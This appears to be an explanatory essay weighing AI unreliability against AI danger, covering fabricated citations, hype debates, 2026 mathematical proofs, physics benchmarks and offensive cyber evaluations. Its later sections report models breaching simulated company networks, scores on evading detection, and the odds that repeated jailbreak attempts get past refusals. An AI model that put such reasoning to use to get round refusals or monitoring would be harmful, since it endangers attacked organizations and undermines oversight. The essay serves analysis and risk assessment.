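If a system makes 100,000 decisions with a 5% error rate and no one reviews them, 5,000 people receive a wrong decision. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors reduce that to 1,000, but real reviewers can catch far fewer. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. Reviewers who caught about 15% of the errors would let about 4,250 of the 5,000 through.

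Journal reviewers do not usually check that every reference exists, so the figure reflects what they look for more than how competent they are. Review works when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree with the machine's output. Idaho's appeals officials lacked the authority. If Osorio's complaint is right, the Florence detective had all three but didn't use them.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and let OpenAI's GPT-5 search legal databases and the web for them. It caught 82.8% overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

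| Error in the brief | Share caught |
|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

The figure for page numbers is low because free public databases often omit the official page numbers. People without a subscription to a commercial database have the same trouble getting access to them.

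Recent agents' stated confidence is often too unreliable to pick out the doubtful cases for a person to check. Someone then has to check every case, which can use up the time the system was meant to save.

### Remedies

Raji and colleagues see a practical advantage in treating bad AI as a faulty product. The law on algorithmic discrimination is often unsettled, but regulators and courts have long experience with goods that don't do what the seller promised. They discuss the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against any misleading claim that matters to consumers, without proving that the company intended to deceive or that anyone believed the claim. It can also act against practices that cause substantial injury if consumers could not reasonably have avoided it and the benefits don't outweigh it.

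Product liability would reach further, because anyone injured by a defective product can sue the maker or seller, even if they never bought it. As of 2022, however, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Courts doubted that software was a "product" and tended to leave financial losses to contract law. Complex software also can't be free of bugs, which makes it hard to say how much testing is enough. Raji and colleagues answer that their cases are simpler, because a court doesn't have to decide how many bugs are tolerable before it can see that a product can't perform its basic function.

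Many of these remedies protect the buyer, but in the worst cases someone else is harmed. Under warranty law, a police department would get roughly its money back for face recognition that didn't work, while Angela Lipps would get nothing for her six months in jail. People in her position have to rely on constitutional and civil rights claims against the officials who used the system. Those claims are also easier to make when the technology doesn't work, because due process forbids arbitrary decisions. The judge in Osorio's case wrote that the constitution does not allow arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. The ruling came at an early stage and does not decide whether the detective is liable.

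Requiring proof that an AI system works before it is sold would prevent harm instead of compensating for it. American rules for AI in medical devices already emphasize performance, and Raji and colleagues recommend certification, industry standards and purchasing contracts that require evidence. A model from the medical records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why such evidence is needed. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model when outside researchers found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated in other hospital settings.

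Such a rule suits a product with one job. A sepsis model can be tested on whether it identifies the right patients, and a benefits formula can be tested similarly. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed job to test, so a workable version of the rule would put the burden of proof on whoever gives it a specific job. For example, a court service that offered a chatbot to people without lawyers would have to show that the chatbot handled their questions accurately.

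### Is this the main present harm?

Users complain about unreliability more than about anything else. In December 2025, a version of Anthropic's Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 26.7% raised unreliability, 22.3% jobs and the economy, 21.9% loss of human autonomy, 13.1% surveillance, 6.7% existential risk and 5% bias. Elsewhere in the interviews, 37% said that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Of the people worried about losing their own thinking skills, 46% had seen that happen.

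That difference is good evidence that unreliability is already a problem and not only a fear. The ranking is weaker evidence that it is the main problem. Respondents could name several worries, 2.3 on average, and for many of them unreliability was not the chief worry. Concern about jobs was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall. Respondents also actively used a chatbot and ran into its mistakes every day, while the victims of a benefits formula or a police search may never have used AI. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) published in June, job loss was the most common fear, at 64%.

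An error can also annoy people without harming them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that 81% of respondents had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, but only 19% said this happened quite often or very often. The survey did not establish how many of them were harmed by it.

Several serious harms do not depend on malfunction. Accurate face recognition would have spared Lipps, but it would also let a government follow anyone through a city. Low pay for the people who label training data is just as unfair when the finished model works. Bias can come from errors, as it did with Rekognition, but software that correctly predicts whom managers would have promoted will also reproduce those managers' prejudices. Despite its title, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the harms of AI that achieves what its developers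 want. It argues that the goal of outperforming people directs investment towards replacing workers and puts economic decisions in the hands of a small technical elite. Much of its economic evidence concerns decades of earlier automation, so it does not measure the effects of recent AI.

The evidence supports the claim that unreliable systems seriously harm people now, but not that they do more harm than systems that work, because nobody has a common scale for comparing six months in jail, a fake citation and a lower wage. Raji and colleagues don't need the stronger claim. They call function a primary concern because it often comes before the other ethical questions. A regulator can use that to decide what to ask first, but not to rank the harms.

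### Will better models solve the problem?

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for a recent fall in fake citations. His database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of 2025, so more than 200 older cases seem to have been added late. The counts for the latest quarters are likely to grow in the same way.

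Progress has also been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significant step backwards. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does show that a newer model isn't automatically more accurate, at least on the free tier. An audit of ten commercial models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), likewise found that improvement depended on the provider.

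As the crude errors disappear, the remaining ones are harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on real decisions that a court had since set aside. A tool that only checks whether a case exists will miss both errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which a lawyer admitted using AI without checking its citations and filed a corrected brief. The new brief removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

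Better language models also do not help someone whose benefits depend on an old formula, or whose face resembles a suspect's in a police database. Agencies can keep such systems for years, and replacing them with better ones does not undo the time people have already spent in jail.

Whether a more reliable language model harms fewer people depends largely on how people respond to the improvement. A lower error rate gives organizations a reason to use a model more widely and check it less. If a new model halves the error rate but an agency then uses it for three times as many unreviewed decisions, the number of people who receive a wrong decision rises by half.

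## The ethics reading: failures as evidence of hype

Many AI ethics scholars treat a documented failure both as a harm and as evidence against the way AI is marketed. Some go further and argue that the fear of an AI catastrophe is part of that marketing.

Hype means claims about what AI can do that go beyond the evidence. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) requires a claim about performance to be precisely worded and supported by either a derivation from theory or reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. A company can meet that standard by reporting high accuracy on a multiple-choice exam, but not if it calls the same result "language understanding". By this definition, a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later.

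### The argument and who makes it

The inference from failures to hype has four steps:

1. Language models fail after changes that should not matter.
2. Their test scores therefore do not show the skill that people take them to show.
3. Claims that AI has general intelligence, or soon will, are therefore inflated.
4. Fear of catastrophe rests on those claims, so it is inflated too.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues for steps 1 and 2 in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She asks why a model can answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with an equivalent one, and her main example is Apple's kiwi problem. She is more careful about step 3 and doesn't take step 4. She grants that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and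 biology. She concludes that whatever internal picture of the world these systems have isn't like ours, and that predictions of machines taking over whole jobs have a poor record.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, accept the whole argument. They made the case in Scientific American in 2023, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, two years before their book *The AI Con* (2025). They wrote that much corporate AI research is "junk science" whose evaluation methods don't measure what they are claimed to measure, and that "AI doomers" cite this research to support a fantasy of all-powerful machines.

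Bender and Hanna reach step 2 differently from Mitchell. In their 2023 essay, they complain that outsiders can't inspect a company's training data and so can't tell whether a model has solved a new problem or repeated an old answer. They don't mention reworded questions. Bender gives her current view in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article from January. She refers to systems that break down in ordinary use only when she summarizes Raji and colleagues, but she still holds that claims about capabilities extrapolate from small, finite tests, and that no technology sold as AI lives up to the "fantastical but ill-defined claims" about it.

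### From failures to doubtful scores

The evidence for step 1 is mixed. Mitchell's main example is weaker than it looked, because many of the details added to such problems were not clearly irrelevant. The Princeton tests are a better example, because rewording alone lowered the agents' accuracy.

Mitchell gives several reasons besides rewording to distrust scores, and these also support step 2. A model may have seen the questions before. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A system may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers reported that a network trained to recognize skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training images. Thais describes a similar case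 in which the language model BERT did well on a test of understanding arguments by using accidental statistical cues in the data.

Exams written for people are also harder to interpret when a language model takes them. The bar exam is a reasonable test of a law graduate partly because no graduate has memorized a large part of the internet. A language model may have, so the same mark is weaker evidence of how it would handle a client.

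These are good reasons to distrust a score until someone has ruled out such explanations. Bender goes further, arguing that claims about a system's capabilities remain unsupported unless someone has a theory of how the system produces its correct answers. That demand is too strong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they had good evidence that it did. Even without a theory, success on many new cases is a reason to expect success on similar ones. But success alone gives little reason to expect success on cases *unlike* those already tested, which is a serious gap for a product that people use for almost everything.

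### Why a proof differs from a test score

A test score matters because it helps predict performance on other questions. A question about counting Oliver's kiwis, for example, is meant to test whether a model can do arithmetic in general. But a proof of an open problem has value on its own, and its validity doesn't depend on how the system found it or whether the system could find it again.

Mitchell's reasons for distrusting scores have little force against such a proof, because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had written. Bender and Hanna objected in 2023 that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that its models solved problems absent from their training data. Open problems make it possible to test that claim without seeing the data.

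AI systems solved many open problems in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company had begun training the model only on 28 August. The model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics, so its success was not a single lucky result.

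OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* followed on 26 October. It announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and with it a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle around. OpenAI also released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

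On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written by hand.

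A Lean proof has to spell out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library.
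- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The number of checkers matters because a checker can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner, who develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an agent try this without instructions to do so. He nevertheless built a formally verified checker, and the community used it on Alpöge's proof.

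### Real results without human-like understanding

The proofs refute the version of step 3 that says brittle language models cannot do original work at the highest level, at least in mathematics. They don't refute Mitchell's narrower conclusion that a system making errors no person would make probably doesn't understand things as people do, even if it can prove theorems. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and few people think they understand the game as a grandmaster does.

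Bender's account of language models also leaves more room for these results than she may have intended. She holds that such models only manipulate linguistic form, meaning the spellings of words and the patterns in which they occur, with no grasp of what the words are about. In 2021 she and her co-authors called them "stochastic parrots" for this reason. But a formal proof can be checked by its form alone. The Lean kernel compares symbols with rules, and the meaning of a term like "prime number" plays no part in the check. Even if Bender is right about how the models work, that doesn't limit what they can do in formal mathematics.

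A weaker version of the parrot charge is that the models only recombine existing methods. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines the methods in OpenAI's October release and finds both new devices and combinations of known ones. It classes the central device in a proof about Serre positivity, a question in algebra, as new. The construction of a fluid flow that can carry out any computation combines three known ideas. Human mathematicians often combine known ideas too, so such combinations are hardly evidence of parroting.

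### The same model in two physics tests

Physics provides the best test of how far these abilities extend, because two groups gave the same model different kinds of work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems contributed by specialists from across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five systems got 21.

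Many of the problems resemble a perturbation test, except that the change affects the answer. The contributors often took a calculation they had published and altered it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem is about black holes in four dimensions, while the paper it is based on deals with five. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, copied formulas from the paper that hold only in five dimensions. Bender and Hanna would expect just this kind of mistake, but Astra adapted the calculation correctly.

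Memory still helped Astra. With web search switched off, it solved 46 problems, many of which rely on formulas from the research literature, so it must have absorbed a good deal of that literature in training. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers leaked, because a few of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. They also ran each system only once. If the 50 problems are a fair sample, Astra's true success rate could be from about 89% to nearly 100%.

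They describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. Somebody has already chosen a theory, asked an interesting question about it, and turned the question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of that process. Forty-two physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks. Each agent received a brief like one a lab head might give at the start of a project, then had to read the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numerical results right and meet every requirement the physicist considered essential to the science.

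Astra passed 23.2% of its runs with the same agent software and effort setting as in the other test. Opus 5.5 did best of the 22 models, passing 27.4% of its runs (46 of 168). It got the numbers right in 45.8% of its runs, but about four in ten of those runs still failed an essential scientific requirement.

The physicists then read through Astra's attempts. Of the 143 failed runs, 48% involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough, and 34% involved a lack of the intuition that tells an expert what matters in an experiment. Some runs had several faults, but ignorance of physics was rarely the problem. In a typical case, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result, so the check couldn't have revealed the mistake.

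A pass rate of 23% is less damning than it sounds, because the original projects took the physicists about 270 days on average and each agent had at most ten hours. The two tests differ in length, difficulty and how much of the problem someone else had set up, so the gap between 98% and 23% doesn't measure the effect of any one of these.

Both groups also found that poor grading had hidden some of Astra's ability. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions. You and colleagues found that nine of Astra's runs had failed unfairly in an earlier round, at a slightly lower effort setting. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, and the group repaired the faulty tasks for the final results. Step 2 therefore gives reason to doubt low scores as well as high ones.

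The range of these abilities counts against another of Bender's claims, that the label "AI" lumps together separate, purpose-built systems and so creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. This is true of a chess program and software that predicts the shapes of proteins, but much less true of Astra, which did calculations in eleven areas of physics and also got a Toyota around a cone course.

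### Hype about peaks and hype about everyday work

People tend to use the word "hype" for two different kinds of claim about AI. One kind is about peak ability, such as whether a model can solve a problem that every expert has failed to solve, and the other is about dependable everyday work, such as whether a model can replace a software engineer. The results of 2026 strongly support claims about peak ability in mathematics, and in physics when the problem is well posed, but they provide little support for claims about everyday work.

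Mitchell collects several claims of the second kind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors and said AI will replace 40% of human jobs by 2030. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought models might be 6 to 12 months away from doing everything software engineers do. That period hasn't quite ended, but in November none of the six models Hong discusses met the standard Epoch applies to its research staff, whose work should suit language models unusually well.

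Mitchell objects that such forecasts treat a job as a collection of fixed tasks, when the person doing it also has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell also quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work.

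This leads to the critics' best reply to the autumn's proofs, which is that a computer can check mathematics but cannot check most other work. The difference is easy to put in numbers. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts. Over 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and a proof checker will pick out the valid one. A brilliant but unreliable model is therefore enough. Now suppose that the same model writes business plans, and that 1% of them are excellent. After 300 attempts its user has about three excellent plans and no cheap way of finding them among the other 297.

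A search for a proof needs only one successful attempt (pass@k), while everyday work usually needs every attempt to succeed (pass^k). An assistant that handles 95% of customers correctly has only a 36% chance of serving twenty in a row without a mistake (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Examples from mathematics show how much the checker contributes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a tool called OSVerify that checked eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision, but another AI-assisted proof came closer to failing. GPT-6 Pro drafted it, then repaired a major error that OSVerify had found. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke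 the proof.

Even a complete formal proof needs some human judgment. OpenAI gave its Yang–Mills result to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computer settles whether such a proof is valid, but people have to decide whether it proves the theorem that the company announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on.

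A checked proof doesn't necessarily explain anything, either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof that people could read. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

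The reply is strong, but in explaining why the proofs don't carry over to office work, it accepts that the proofs are real. That is hard to reconcile with Bender and Hanna's 2023 description of language models as enormous Magic 8 Balls. Their writings from January and earlier predate the proofs, so they don't answer this evidence.

AI systems can also do dependable work without automatic checking. In the physics calculations, Astra got 49 of 50 problems right with one attempt at each and no access to the graders' answer key. This is evidence that it is reliable on that particular kind of task, though nobody has yet tested whether it remains so when the problems are reworded.

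Bender's practical advice suits this situation better than her general verdict. She told GeekWire in 2025 that people should judge automation case by case, asking, among other things, whether the evaluation truly models the task. A Lean check fully meets that standard because the task is to produce a valid proof. *FrontierPhysics* models a physicist's job better than *TheoPhysEval* does, but neither helps much in deciding whether a chatbot should advise tenants facing eviction.

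### From inflated claims to inflated fear

Bender and Hanna support step 4 by arguing that enthusiasts and alarmists make the same mistake. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 KQED podcast interview, Bender said that both groups believe AI is a real thing, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about whether it will solve all our problems or kill us all. Warning that a product might end humanity also advertises how powerful it is.

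They are right that companies can benefit from such warnings. That is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond a chief executive's word, but not to think the warnings false. A drug company that warns of a dangerous interaction may also be advertising the drug's strength, but patients should still find out whether the interaction is real. Hanna adds that the two groups are often the same people, or move in the same circles. Her example was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. She said that he works at OpenAI, but he had left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly.

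Bender's objection to what she calls "citations to the future" is more substantial. She says that nobody excuses a car's poor mileage on the grounds that a later model will do better, yet people constantly excuse AI in this way. This is sound advice for buyers, since a hospital should buy software for what it does now. Assessing a risk is different, because the point is to prepare for something that hasn't happened yet. Engineers design dams for floods larger than any on record, though they need evidence about how likely such floods are, and many forecasts about AI have offered little evidence. But a model's present weakness is a poor guide to what its successors will be unable to do. In 2023, a correct forecast that language models would settle the most famous problems in mathematics within three years would also have looked like hype.

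Step 4 also depends on the premise that fear of catastrophe rests on claims of general intelligence, which is true of some versions of the fear. If someone expects a single system to outthink people at everything, evidence of weak judgment and poor intuition is a reason to think such a system is further away. Williams asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The answer depends partly on whether ability in mathematics carries over to less tidy problems, and the physics results leave that in doubt. But showing that claims of general intelligence are inflated does not address the fear of a system that excels only at breaking into computer networks.

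## The safety reading: a few strong capabilities are enough for danger

A system's weakness is reassuring only if the harm in question requires the skill that the system lacks. An AI that miscounts objects in photographs would make a poor warehouse inspector, but that weakness wouldn't stop it from breaking into a company's network. Many AI safety researchers therefore think that a list of AI's failures is a poor guide to its dangers until someone identifies a specific harm and the skills it requires.

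Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes this argument to people who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost everything people can, is coming soon. It argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model strong in biology and little else, and that large-scale cyberattacks don't require general intelligence either. It compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. If progress stays uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

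GPT-6 Astra only partly fits that description. It is very good at hacking, but it is also good at mathematics and coding, and its mediocre areas are scattered among its strong ones. Its dangerous hacking skill came as part of a product that people buy for ordinary work.

### When a weakness is reassuring

Go provides a clear case of a superhuman system with a glaring weakness. In 2023 a strong amateur repeatedly beat a leading Go program that could beat the best professionals. The amateur won by slowly surrounding a group of the program's stones, a threat that far weaker human players would notice. Before this, most people would have assumed that any player at that level would see such a threat.

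The defeat also supports the other side of the argument, because the amateur won by exploiting a weakness that researchers had deliberately searched for. Opponents can use an AI system's weakness at the task itself once they find it, but its weaknesses at unrelated tasks don't protect them.

Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that judging AI by its worst performance, which looks cautious, is closer to incautious when abilities are very uneven. By the time the weakest skills match people's, the strongest will be far ahead. A weakness can also add to the danger. In Coey's example, a model that is good at explaining biological weapons but bad at judging moral intent might not recognize someone it shouldn't help.

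A missing skill also matters less when a person can supply it. Toner, who thinks that lasting unevenness is compatible with great disruption, suggests that teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time because people can cover for the AI's weak points. Toner has legitimate work in mind, and so does Coey, who offers a simple model of it. A job consists of *n* steps, all of which have to go right. If *qᴬᴵ* and *qᴴ* are the chances that the AI and the person complete a given step, and each step goes to whichever of them is better at it, the chance of finishing the job is the product

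∏ max(*qᴬᴵ*, *qᴴ*)

The same model works for a crime. With invented numbers for a three-step attack on a company:

| Step | AI alone | Criminal alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way in | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Take over the network | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Turn the access into money | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| All three | 8% | 0.8% | 65% |

The AI is still very bad at the last step, but the pair succeeds eight times as often as the AI alone. Coey notes that some jobs are too messy to split this way, and an attack that needs quick decisions throughout may be one of them.

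### Why an unreliable attacker can succeed

Some systems have the necessary skill but use it successfully only part of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding in all ten. It would be useless as an employee who has to get ten tasks right in a row, but dangerous as an attacker who needs to get in only once.

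The 30% comes from a real test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. The institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

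| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Practically zero |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 95% | Practically 100% | 60% |

Doubling the success rate from 30% to 60% makes a run of ten successes about a thousand times more likely, but it hardly matters to an attacker who has ten attempts and needs one success. Reliability is therefore the wrong measure for deciding when to worry about attacks. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but even at 7%, an attacker with ten attempts would have a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

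The calculation holds only if one success is enough, the attacker can recognize success, and failures are cheap. Recognizing success is easy with a break-in. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average, as long as failure has no other consequences. At $200 per attempt and a 30% success rate, that is about $667.

Independence is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose a model can always break into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven. Its success rate on a randomly chosen network is 30%, but ten attempts on the same network are no better than one, so a spy who wants one particular ministry's files gains nothing by repeating the attack. A thief who will rob anybody can try ten different companies and has the full 97% chance of getting into at least one.

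### Break-ins at the first attempt

By December 2026 the best models no longer needed repeated attempts, at least on one network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find, and its security was stronger. People gave the models a goal and no further help.

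Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 74%. The Princeton group rarely found such consistency in customer service and web research, and this model achieved it while still falling short of Epoch's standard for employees. However, all twelve runs targeted the same network. They measure the model's consistency but not its robustness, since the institute did not test whether the model still got in when incidental details of the network changed.

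The argument from repeated attempts doesn't apply if a model's success rate is zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate may have been zero, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Zero Energy differs from real companies. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. It was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, though they had no login details. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. But a small network offers fewer ways in, and the institute, quoted by Thesis9, describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks better software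 around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve them.

The missing defenders matter most, because hiding from them seems to be a weak point. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the model's cyber skills, Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every task that involved finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol, so its skills are uneven even within hacking. An attacker has to stay hidden to remain in a well-guarded network for months, so by the safety researchers' own test, this weakness is reassuring where defenders are monitoring the network.

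Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The apparent conflict with the Zero Energy result may arise because the two evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Both results can be true if Astra can breach systems that follow good standard security practice but not the best-defended ones.

By OpenAI's own threshold, a model has "Critical" cyber ability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rated both Astra models Critical, and the institute says its results support the rating. Neither criterion mentions general intelligence or reliability at ordinary work.

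### What stands between the model and an attack

The public gets these models with the safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once with Astra, and an over 99% chance with Sol.

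The real figure for Astra is probably lower. OpenAI monitors accounts and makes the model more cautious towards users it considers high-risk, so the tenth attempt is likely to be harder than the first. The calculation still shows why a company cannot rely on refusals alone. Even with a high refusal rate, a determined person has decent odds of succeeding unless something else limits the number of attempts.

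Attackers can also avoid OpenAI's safeguards by using other models. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Cheap open models and illegally resold access to better ones had made attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive.

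Those attacks support the argument from repeated attempts better than the argument from superhuman skill. The attackers did only what a typical criminal could already do, but they could do it more often and to more organizations. None of the attacks that the NCSC describes involved original research of the kind that AI models carried out inside Zero Energy. After the Zero Energy result, though, the NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

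Brittleness may favour attackers. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official whom Martin quotes, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that a defender's mistakes can do more harm to the defender. An attacking agent that misjudges a server wastes a few dollars, whereas a defending agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records system causes the harm it was meant to prevent. The attacker needs only one success in k attempts (pass@k), while much of the defender's work requires all k attempts to succeed (pass^k).

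Some defensive uses of AI, however, can tolerate failures. A company that searches its own software for flaws needs only one agent out of many to find each flaw, and it can check the finding before changing anything. Toner argues that AI's unevenness makes it more urgent to develop such protective uses now, so that AI becomes good at them rather than bad.

### A flaw that experts had missed

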